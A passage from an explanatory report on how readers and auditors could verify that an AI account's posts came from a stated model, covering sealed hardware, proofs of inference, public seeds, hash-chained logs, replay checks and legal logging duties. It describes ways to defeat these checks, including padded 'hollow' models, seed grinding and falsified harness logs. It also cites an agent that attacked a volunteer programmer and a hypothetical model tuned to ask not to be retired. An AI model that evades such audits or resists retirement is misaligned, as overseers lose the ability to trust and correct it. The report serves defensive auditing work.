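Chuang and colleagues describe three remedies. The most thorough is better memory encryption, which would stop repeated data from producing recognisable patterns. It would require new processors, and doing it efficiently for the large memories that servers use is still a research problem.

The other two remedies restrict where the processor can be. In one, a cloud company confirms that the machine is in its data centre. In the other, readers accept reports only from a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Several blockchain projects were introducing these checks when Chuang and colleagues described them in 2026. Both checks would stop an operator from using a modified server at home, if the cloud company keeps the operator away from the hardware.

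This arrangement is good for most AI accounts, because a large cloud company has little reason to help a customer fake a chatbot's posts and a lot to lose if caught. Jin and colleagues' agents depended on trusting Amazon, which both owned the machines and certified the reports. The arrangement is much weaker when the account's operator owns the data centre, as xAI does.

xAI could rent a sealed machine from an unrelated cloud company and keep Grok's signing key there. But if the model stayed in xAI's own data centre, an employee could send a typed sentence to the rented machine, which would sign it as Grok's. To prevent that, xAI would have to run the model on the other company's sealed hardware too, and trust the same seal to protect its weights.

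## Can a mathematical proof show which model wrote a text?

Signatures and sealed hardware both require readers to trust the provider that signs, the chip's maker or the owner of the data centre. A proof of inference (running a trained model) requires much less trust. The provider computes a file showing that a model with certain weights produces the text when given a certain context. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights or trusting the provider. The check relies on mathematical assumptions, such as that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

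Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. By November 2026, one GPU could prove in a minute and a half that a long reply came from a mid-sized open model.

### How the scheme works

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. It typically divides the weights into pieces, hashes each piece together with a secret random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains.
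2. The provider runs the model on the context and records the intermediate results of every layer.
3. It computes a proof that these results obey the model's equations, starting from the context and the committed weights and ending with the published text.
4. A reader gives the commitment, the context, the text and the proof to a checking program, which accepts or rejects them.

If the proof reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

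The reader needs to get the commitment from somewhere other than the account. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proposes a public registry that lists the commitment when the model is released. *NanoZK* (2026) has the checker compare the commitment with the model's announced identity. Anyone can download an open model's weights and recompute the commitment, but with a closed model, readers can confirm only that the provider is still using the weights it committed to.

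### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). A provider claims that their product *C* has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). In Freivalds' test, the random check that VeriAttn ran in a sealed processor, the checker picks a random list such as *w* = (2, 5) and calculates

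*Bw* = (4, 17), *A*(*Bw*) = (38, 80), *Cw* = (38, 80).

The last two agree, so the claim passes. If the provider had given 13 instead of 12, *Cw* would have been (38, 85) and the check would have failed. The checker would miss that error only if the second random number were 0, which has a one in two billion chance if the checker draws from two billion numbers. As with VeriAttn, the check saves a lot of work only when the tables are large.

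But the checker still needs *B*, which in a language model is usually a table of secret weights. Proof systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck. The checker also picks random numbers for the rows, say 3 and 1, which reduces the claim about all of *C* to a claim about one number, 3 × 38 + 1 × 80 = 194. The same weighting turns *A* into (6, 10), so the provider has to show that

6 × 4 + 10 × 17 = 194.

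The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers, 6 + 4*t* and 4 + 13*t*, and sends their product, *g*(*t*) = 24 + 94*t* + 52*t*². The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 24 + 170 = 194, then picks a random *t*, say 3. The provider now only has to show that the lines equal 18 and 43 at *t* = 3, since 18 × 43 = 774 = *g*(3).

A provider that lied about the total would have to send a wrong *g*. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of *t*, so a random *t* almost always exposes the lie. Longer sums take more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so 5,120 terms take 13 rounds.

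The provider still has to prove two numbers, 43 and 18. The 43 is a weighted sum of the entries in *B*, and the provider proves it against the commitment to the weights. The 18 is a weighted sum of the entries in *A*, which is the output of the previous layer, so the provider proves it by repeating the process on that layer. Continuing layer by layer takes the proof from the text back to the context.

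The provider derives each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so no checker has to be present to pick the numbers. The provider cannot know a number before fixing the claims that number will test. Anyone can check the finished file at any later time.

### Why language models are harder

A proof needs equations that hold exactly, but ordinary models round their numbers, and the results can shift slightly when the GPU is also handling other requests. If the shift changes one token, every later token may change too.

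Solberg's system, Sable, handles this by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the whole-number version gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. An AI account that ran such a version would be using a close variant of the usual model, and its disclosed configuration should identify that version.

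The model's attention step uses exponentials and divisions, which sumcheck can't handle directly, so Sable publishes tables of permitted inputs and outputs and proves that every pair the model used appears in a table. Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its share of the work grows with the length of the text. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half the work, and the proof involves some 700 billion table look-ups.

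A dishonest provider could also exploit the arithmetic to pass off a wrong total as a right one. To save time, Sable calculates modulo a prime, so numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Its prime is 2,130,706,433, so 2,130,706,438 counts as 5. The proof must also show that no number grew large enough to wrap.

Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the ordinary model unchanged. The system accepts an operation if its result is within a calculated rounding error of the exact answer. To reduce computation, it checks only a random sample of the operations.

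### From days to minutes

In Song's summary of the early results, ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors to prove a run of GPT-2, already an old and very small model. Qu, Sun and colleagues later cut the proof time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds in *zkGPT*. In 2024, zkLLM proved one pass through the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 in 803 seconds. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens, which needs one pass per token, would therefore take about 18 days.

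That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. But a provider that already has the complete reply can run the model over all of it in one pass and prove that pass, as Sable does. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token.

The table compares four systems. They ran on different hardware, so small differences in time mean little.

| System | Model tested | Proving time | Checking time | Main conditions |
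|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 803 s | 4 s | Proves every operation; weights stay hidden |
| TensorCommitments (2026) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 0.1 s | 0.01 s | Checks selected layers; checker has the weights |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | Proves every operation; only for public weights |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 570 s | 10.8 s | Checks a sample of operations; weights stay hidden |

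Anthropic's FlashProve, a separate system from Song's, works on the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU when it handles 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows the passage. An optional mode covers every token of a stored reply, but it checks them against a looser standard than whether each was the model's first choice. An operator could also cut off the end of a reply, and the rest would still pass. Sable prevents this by proving that the model stopped where the text ends.

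Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. For an account that posted every half hour, proofs would cost about $3 a day, which a company and some hobbyists could afford. But each proof is about 135 megabytes, so few people would download one to check a post on X. Solberg calls it an auditor's proof and plans to replace it with a smaller proof that the checking program accepted the original.

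Sable's proofs also reveal small pieces of the model's weights. A reader could reconstruct the whole model from about 19,000 proofs, which an account posting every half hour would publish in 13 months. This is harmless for an open model, but it rules out using Sable for Claude or Grok.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 to develop such proofs. The company's first benchmarks, which it labelled alpha results, came from a single GPU.

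### What the cheap checks miss

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) is thousands of times faster than zkLLM because it checks only part of the computation instead of proving all of it. The provider commits to the intermediate results of every layer. The checker then chooses some layers, asks for particular numbers from them, recalculates those numbers and compares them with the provider's. The checker must have the model's weights to do this.

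This method added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) for the provider and 12 milliseconds (0.12%) for the checker to a LLaMA-2 run that took 10.165 seconds. The checks caught 96.02% of the attacks the researchers tried, such as adding noise to the model or tampering with the prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method with a similar trade-off. Its check of a smaller LLaMA-2 model took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but its proof was nearly 20 times as large as zkLLM's.

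A detection rate of 96% is useful to a customer who buys thousands of answers, because a provider that cheats regularly will soon get caught. It is less reassuring for a reader checking a single post.

FlashProve-Next has the same weakness, and Song quantifies it. Song designed it to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, because that substitution makes a large part of the computation wrong. Song writes that at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. Even a 10% limit is far too loose for an AI account, since adding a single "not" can reverse what a post claims.

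Its measured results also fall well short of the goal, which is to cover the large closed models that companies sell:

- For the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3, it proved complete replies with a full set of samples. The run in the table used 153 samples, relied on an outsider to supply the random choice of what to check, and took 103 times as long as generating the reply. A version with 315 samples, which needs no outsider, took 3,878 seconds.
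- For a 4-billion-weight model, it proved a complete reply with only six samples.
- For a 30-billion-weight model, it proved one component. That test exposed pieces of the weights and did not connect the checked numbers to the reply that the model gave.

Song's figures for larger models are estimates. To limit the work, Song suggests recording every response but proving at most 1% of them. Readers of an AI account would mostly want proof of the few posts that caused a stir, so they would need a say in which posts the provider proves.

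### A valid proof for the wrong model

If the provider proves every operation rather than a sample, the proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces this text under the declared architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers). Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that these weights need not belong to the model customers think they are getting. A provider can take a small model and add weights that don't affect its output, giving it the layout of a large one. It can then commit to the padded model and advertise the larger size, but answer customers with the small one. Both models produce the same text, so every proof is valid.

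In one test, a six-layer model passed as one with 12 layers, each twice as wide. A real model of the larger size took about three times as long to generate each token. The cryptography worked correctly, but it was not designed to show how much work the provider had done.

Gong and colleagues consider several remedies and find none that fully solves the problem. A provider could prove that its weights are not mostly zeros, but cleverer padding might pass that test too. Auditors could set difficult tasks to see whether the model performs as its size would suggest. Sealed hardware could record what ran, but this would again require trusting the chip. The attack does not apply if the weights are public, or if the checker can compare the commitment with a known reference model. Song treats the official commitment as the model's identity and gives up on proving its size.

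That is good enough for most readers of an AI account, who care which model wrote a post, not how many layers it has. But the same gap allows a more relevant trick, because a person can train a message into a model's weights. A company that runs an account for its own chatbot could train a copy of the model a little further, until it regularly asked not to be retired. The company could then commit to that copy and prove that the copy wrote every post.

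The best protection is to require one commitment for each product name. If the account's posts and the replies ordinary customers receive all verify against the same commitment, the company can't keep a special copy for the account. It would have to sell the altered model to everyone, and outside testers could notice the change.

### Fixing the seed before the draft

A proof also has to cover the random draw that picks each token. Sable uses a seed to calculate a number between 0 and 1 for each token. If "yes" has a probability of 80% and "no" has 20%, a number below 0.8 gives "yes" and any other number gives "no". If the context and seed stay the same, pressing "regenerate" gives the same text.

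An operator who can choose the seed can try 50 of them, pick the most striking draft and publish a valid proof for it. In Sable, the customer supplies a random number, and the system hashes it with the prompt, the sampling settings and the commitment to the weights to make the seed. This protects a customer from a dishonest provider. But the operator of an AI account is the customer, and could keep supplying new numbers. FlashProve-Next has a similar problem, because the provider draws one of the numbers that feed its sampling. Song says the system doesn't prevent repeated attempts with that number.

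The seed should therefore come from a source that neither of them controls, such as a public service that issues a new random number every minute. The order of events matters:

1. The operator publishes a hash of the complete context and names a future minute.
2. The service issues its random number for that minute.
3. The program combines that number with the context to make the seed, generates the post, and publishes it with the proof.

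If the operator saw the random number first, they could reword the context 50 times and get 50 different drafts to choose from. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, would not prevent this, because rewording the context can still change the text. The operator must also publish only one hash for each minute. Otherwise, they could prepare 50 contexts in advance and later reveal only the one that produced the best draft.

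Solberg notes that a provider could also select outputs by refusing to answer until it gets a seed it likes, and suggests that customers count the refusals or make the provider commit to answering before it learns the seed. Similarly, an operator whose AI account runs on a half-hourly schedule could generate 48 drafts a day, each with a fairly chosen seed, and post only the best one. To prevent this, the account could announce its posting times in advance and publish whatever the model produces.

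### What a perfect proof would settle

If every post came with a proof of the whole computation, an official commitment and a public seed, these would show that a language model wrote the text, and any later edit would invalidate the proof. They would also show which model wrote it, provided that the official commitment belongs to the model of that name.

A proof can also settle most of the claim about the disclosed configuration. Sable's checker needs the whole context, including the system prompt. FlashProve-Next can keep the system prompt secret, but the provider has to commit to it, so readers can tell when it changes. If Grok had run under such a scheme in May 2025, whoever altered its prompt at 3:15 a.m. would have had to publish a new commitment or let the proofs fail. The new commitment would have shown that the prompt had changed, but not how. Neither system can show that a web page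 or saved note in the context is genuine, because the proof takes the program's input as given.

Even a perfect proof protects against dictation no better than a provider's signature does. If the operator tells the model "Repeat this exactly" and supplies a sentence, the output still gets a valid proof, so somebody has to read the context to detect the dictation. A public seed limits selection, because it stops the operator from regenerating a post until they get a version they like, but the operator still decides what goes into the context.

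The proof also doesn't restrict who can post to the account. Anyone with the password could still publish their own text, although they would have no proof to attach. Readers would notice only if the account had promised a proof with every post and somebody was checking.

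## What records would let an auditor check a post, and who must keep them?

An auditor can detect a dictated post only by reading what the model was given, so someone must keep a record of it. When an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer programmer, its operator's private messages were never made public, so nobody could determine whether the operator had ordered the attack. To settle such a dispute, a log would have to cover everything from whatever triggered the post to its publication, including unpublished drafts.

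### A record for one post

The table shows a possible record, with shortened hashes, for the invented post "I have asked the company not to retire me". The last column gives the best source for each item, because the operator's own log is weak evidence when the operator is under suspicion.

| Item | Sample entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | 2026-12-01/0029, repeated in every log | Operator's program |
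| Trigger | Half-hourly timer, 14:00:00 UTC | Operator's program |
| Model | Name and version; hash of weights 9a40… | Provider |
| Configuration | System prompt version 12, hash c7d2…; web search on; temperature 0.8 | Provider |
| Context | 6,214 tokens, full text in an encrypted file; hash 31fb… | Provider |
| Seeds | 771204, 771205, 771206 | Provider |
| Drafts | Three, full text in an encrypted file; hashes 08be…, d613…, 5e1c… | Provider |
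| Approval | M. Okafor chose the third draft at 14:03:40 | Company's log-in service |
| Edits | None | Operator's program |
| Published post | Post 48120 at 14:03:42; hash of text 5e1c…; sent with the program's access key | Platform |
| Previous entry | Hash 77ac… | Operator's program |

The published text has the same hash as the third draft, so nobody edited it. But Okafor chose it from three drafts, so the claim that nobody selected the text is false. An auditor could read the two rejected drafts, and could read the context to see whether anyone had told the model what to write.

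The record of a person's approval needs to come from outside the agent's program. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file. Zhao counts this as a breach of the company's policy because the only evidence of approval is the agent's own log. An approval from a separate log-in service is better evidence, though it shows only which staff account approved the post, not whether anyone read it first.

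Existing guidance requires less than this. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard on agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. An operator could therefore follow the draft by recording that an agent had published something, without recording what it published.

### Deciding what to check

The claim "Our bot writes its own posts" is too vague to audit. Zhao would have the operator first specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle whether the policy was followed, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For an AI account, the claim might become "Every post between November 1 and 30, 2026 was the first draft that the named model produced under configuration 12, and no person edited it." The auditor would check this against the platform's list of posts, the provider's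 record of requests and the operator's log.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. One post that clearly broke the rule is enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the auditor must show that the records cover every post and that every post complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should say which record is missing.

An auditor needs more than the operator's log to support the claim that no person wrote the posts. Suppose one operator types a post and leaves it out of the log, while another never types anything. Their logs could be identical, so an auditor can't use them to tell the two operators apart. Zhao proves more generally that if an audited party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can confirm that party's claim.

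### How a hash chain protects a log

An operator can also change a log after writing it. Linking the entries in a hash chain, as AEX does with the pieces of a response, makes such changes easier to detect. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which each entry's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents.

A toy version with three-digit hashes shows how this works. Each entry records how many drafts the program requested for a post. To calculate an entry's hash, multiply the previous hash by 37, add 11 times the number of drafts and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 100. (A real hash function is much harder to fool.)

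| Entry | Original drafts | Original hash | Altered drafts | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 711 | 1 | 711 |
| 2 | 50 | 857 | 1 | 318 |
| 3 | 1 | 720 | 1 | 777 |

Suppose the operator wants to hide the 50 drafts behind the second post and changes the 50 to 1. The entry's hash should now be 318, but the log still has 857. If the operator corrects that hash, the third hash is wrong, because it depends on the second. So the operator has to recalculate every later hash, which produces a consistent chain ending in 777.

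An auditor who sees only the new chain will find nothing wrong with it, but anyone who wrote down 720 earlier will know the log has changed. The operator therefore has to publish the latest hash somewhere they can't alter it later, such as a public timestamping service.

The outside party should also record the number of entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that removing entries from the end of a valid chain leaves another valid chain. In the example, an operator could delete the third entry and present a log that ends correctly in 857.

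An operator who publishes the hash once a day can still rewrite that day's entries before doing so. An account that posts every half hour could publish a new hash with each post, since a hash is only a few dozen characters long.

### Finding posts that are missing from the log

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

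In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. They then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times, but a second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed every falsehood.

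Careful reading was a poor substitute. The researchers altered 115 other logs in one place each, then gave readers altered and unaltered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies as altered, and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, voting by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

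Comparing two logs worked much better. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also found that 15 of the 84 unaltered logs were missing real model output, because SWE-agent, a widely used harness, doesn't record replies it rejects. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

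AI accounts have an advantage here because their public posts provide a second record. An auditor can take the platform's list of posts and look for a log entry with the same post number and text hash. If an account published 336 posts in a week and 335 of them match, the remaining post is unexplained. A person may have typed it, or the program may have crashed before saving the entry. Zhao reaches the same conclusion about an email that appears in the mail server's records but not in the agent's log. The platform could help by showing whether the post came through the program's access key or from someone logged in through a browser.

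The auditor should also check that each log entry has a matching post. If one doesn't, the operator may have deleted the post, as Andy Ayrey did with two of Truth Terminal's. The platform's list should therefore include deleted posts.

The provider's records can show how many drafts the operator rejected, which the public list can't. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of all 708 model calls from a set of runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. An operator could still generate drafts elsewhere, but to use one, they would have to either put an instruction in the account's context or publish a post that matches no recorded output.

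Neither log shows that the information given to the model was true. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of the model's messages contained the false result, but a separate record of the programs that had run revealed the change in all 11 cases. The operator of an AI account could invent a news article to provoke a reaction, so the auditor needs the address of each web page given to the model and, ideally, an independent copy.

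These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the outside log is honest, so for an AI account, someone other than the operator must keep it.

### Running the model again

An auditor can also try a replay, but rounding often prevents an exact match, because a rounded sum depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

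The order depends partly on how many requests a GPU is processing together. *DiFR* cites an experiment, published in September 2025, in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same input 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, even though it always picked the most likely token and so had no deliberate randomness.

Thinking Machines also showed how to prevent this with software that adds the numbers in the same order however many requests there are. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a smaller Qwen model gave 1,000 identical answers with this software, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, reduced that loss to about 34%.

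The slowdown made providers reluctant to use this software for ordinary customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exactly repeatable output could slow every request in the same batch, cutting throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text as usual, then checking it and redoing any part that differs. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the batches the same shape, which avoids most of the slower software.

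Exact replay may now be practical for some large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company DeepSeek built its own software to make training and running the model repeatable, "with minimal performance overhead". If the auditor can use the same software and hardware, *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers, now looks too pessimistic in calling exact reproduction infeasible. Changing the hardware can still alter the text, although *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that gives the same results however many chips share the model.

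If an exact match isn't possible, the auditor can allow for rounding. *DiFR* feeds the recorded text through the model and checks each token against the one the seed should have picked. Many programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so the auditor can recreate them. The table gives an invented example at temperature 1.

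| Next word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| retire | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| replace | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| promote | −4.00 | 0.20 | −3.80 |

The auditor's copy of the model would choose "retire". If the post contains "replace" instead, its total differs from that of "retire" by only 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the post contains "promote", the difference is 5.90, so somebody probably changed the word or used another model or configuration.

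In the *DiFR* experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could detect weights stored at much lower precision (4 bits each) within 300 tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, it scored above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation from honest runs. Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one Qwen model tested across several kinds of GPU, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

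A 60-token post is too short to reveal small changes to the model or its settings. But a post the model wrote should differ from the replay in only about one token, and only slightly, whereas a sentence that a person typed would probably differ in many places. This is an inference from how the method works, since the experiments tested altered models and settings rather than human edits.

Some faster checks compare only the model's internal calculations and ignore how it chose its tokens. These are a poor fit for AI accounts because a post written by a person could pass. *DiFR* warns that someone could write any text, run it through the correct model to get the right internal values, and pass the check.

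Replay also requires the exact weights, which the provider would have to keep after retiring the model.

### When a provider searches its logs

On June 18, 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll. It looked like an error message from an account that had run out of GPT-4o credit, and it included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration. People took it as proof that a bot was running the account.

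OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports, from the company's own data, that its models did not write an error message posted by an X account. Someone appeared to have made the message by hand. The models had written earlier replies for the account, mostly under instructions to be argumentative. An insult in another of the account's posts was missing from the model's output, so something other than the model had added it before publication.

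The account had therefore published model output, model output with added text, and a message that a person had probably typed while posing as a malfunctioning bot. Stylometry might have suggested some of this, but OpenAI could compare the posts with its models' outputs.

The public could check only part of the finding. Anyone could see from a screenshot that the supposed error message contained invalid code and got the model's name wrong. Readers had to trust OpenAI for the rest, because it didn't publish the underlying logs with its findings. OpenAI had some interest in showing that the famous Russian bot was not its customer, though it admitted that its models had written other posts for the account. A company's search also covers only its own models, so that search alone can't rule out that another company's model wrote a post.

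Provider logs can also connect an agent to a customer. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to do this when victims can see what an agent does but not who runs it:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string in something the agent will read, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
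3. Each participating provider searches its logs around that time for the string.
4. A match identifies the customer account behind the agent, which the provider can then warn, suspend or disclose through legal process.

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is hiding could use software to rewrite every message before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. For this case, the investigator puts a secret combination of ordinary features in the messages, such as a topic and a tone of voice, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them. The operator can't remove these features without also removing information the agent needs for its task.

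The distinctive string can be any passage long enough to be unique in the period searched. In the MJ Rathbun case, the volunteer's comment on GitHub might have worked if the operator's several providers had kept their logs and agreed to search them.

This method identifies an account but doesn't show who decided on the words. If there is a match, the provider could find the session, which should contain the operator's instructions. If an AI account answers a message containing the code and no provider has a record of the code, a person may have typed the answer, or the operator may be running a model at home, which the method can't trace.

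### What published system prompts show

The public usually has only the system prompt that an operator chooses to publish. After someone changed Grok's prompt without permission in May 2025, xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub. Neowin (2025) described this as an effort to build trust in Grok. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions about handling requests and no sign of an attempt to influence the content of Grok's answers.

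Publishing the prompt lets readers look for instructions that explain a strange post and compare versions to see what xAI says it changed. If the same model is available through xAI's API, they can also run it with the published prompt and see whether it behaves like the account.

Neither report on the announcement connects the published text to the prompt on xAI's servers. An employee could change the live prompt without updating the GitHub copy. The GitHub copy also wouldn't show a mistake like the update that restored Grok's old instructions that July, unless a person or a program copied the live prompt there.

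Users can ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt, and a close match with the published version would be some evidence that the published version is real. But the model may leave out a line or invent one, and an operator can tell it to recite the official version. An instruction could also be in the account's saved notes, which are part of the context but not of the prompt.

Signed responses that cover the prompt, or proofs like Song's, would close much of this gap. Without this kind of evidence, a company can publish one prompt and use another without anyone outside noticing. A published prompt still has some value, because a company that publishes a false one risks exposure by an employee or a court.

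### Who has to keep logs by law?

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The article doesn't mention prompts, seeds or rejected drafts.

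Two other articles of the Act cover who must keep the logs. Article 19, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page, applies to providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name. Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

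These duties don't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, after an amendment in July 2026 they start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Zhao gives the same dates for Article 12.

The EU AI Act doesn't treat an ordinary social media account as high-risk just because an AI writes its posts. Grok's joking replies, Truth Terminal and a hobbyist's blogging agent would normally fall outside the Act's logging rules for high-risk systems. A bot built to influence how people vote could be covered, because Annex III includes systems intended for that purpose. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from deployers' duties. Article 50's disclosure rules apply to many more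 accounts, but they don't require a log of who wrote each post.

No general US federal law makes the operator of an AI account record how a post was produced. Parties to a federal lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records once they can foresee the case, but this doesn't help if the operator never made a log or had already deleted it. The UK's Online Safety Act makes platforms keep records of their risk assessments, not of the prompts behind posts. Platforms' own rules on automated accounts mainly concern labels and spam.

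Standards may eventually give operators a common format for logs. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by August 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval. Neither would by itself require the operator of an ordinary account to keep records. A platform could do more by requiring logs from accounts that carry an official AI label, at least those with more than a certain number of followers.

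### Keeping less private data

A full log could do serious harm if it leaked, because an account that answers thousands of people would collect a lot of information about them. Storing only hashes reduces that risk, but then an auditor can't read the text to look for dictation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that records a hash of each prompt and response by default and keeps the full text only on request.

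As a compromise, the system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the full text and stores it beside a hash. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the text but keeps the hash permanently, so the chain remains valid. The log still shows that a particular request existed, but nobody can recover its text from the log.

Six months would be a sensible default for AI accounts too, with a longer period for any post that someone has formally disputed. A complaint would have to reach the operator, the provider and the platform before the six months end, or one of them might delete records the others need.

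Courts can override such limits, but doing so can weaken users' privacy. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new chats under the order ended that September. An order limited to one AI account's records from a few days would intrude on privacy much less, but a judge can make one only if the provider can separate those records from the rest.

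### Letting an inspector in

Another way to protect private data is to let an inspector examine it inside the company and publish only the conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

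METR used its access to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, but similar access would also suit checking who wrote the posts at a company that runs an AI account on its own model, as xAI does with Grok. An inspector could read the prompt on the server, search for discarded drafts and check which employees could post. The inspector could then report that a person had edited post 48120 without revealing anyone's messages or the company's model weights, so redactions should matter less than in a report on a model's capabilities.

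The main weakness of a permanent inspector is that the company decides whether to admit them and could end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. The inspector may also become reluctant to criticise a company whose cooperation they need. A legal right of access would help with both problems. A permanent inspector would be excessive for a hobbyist's account, where it would be more practical to ask the provider and the platform for their records of a disputed post.

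The inspector also has to choose which posts to examine, because an operator would naturally offer ones that would pass. Random sampling is fair but can miss rare interventions. If a person wrote 10 of an account's 1,000 posts, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of about 260. A program can easily compare all 1,000 posts with the provider's output. The inspector can then read the context behind the posts that don't match and those that people have disputed.
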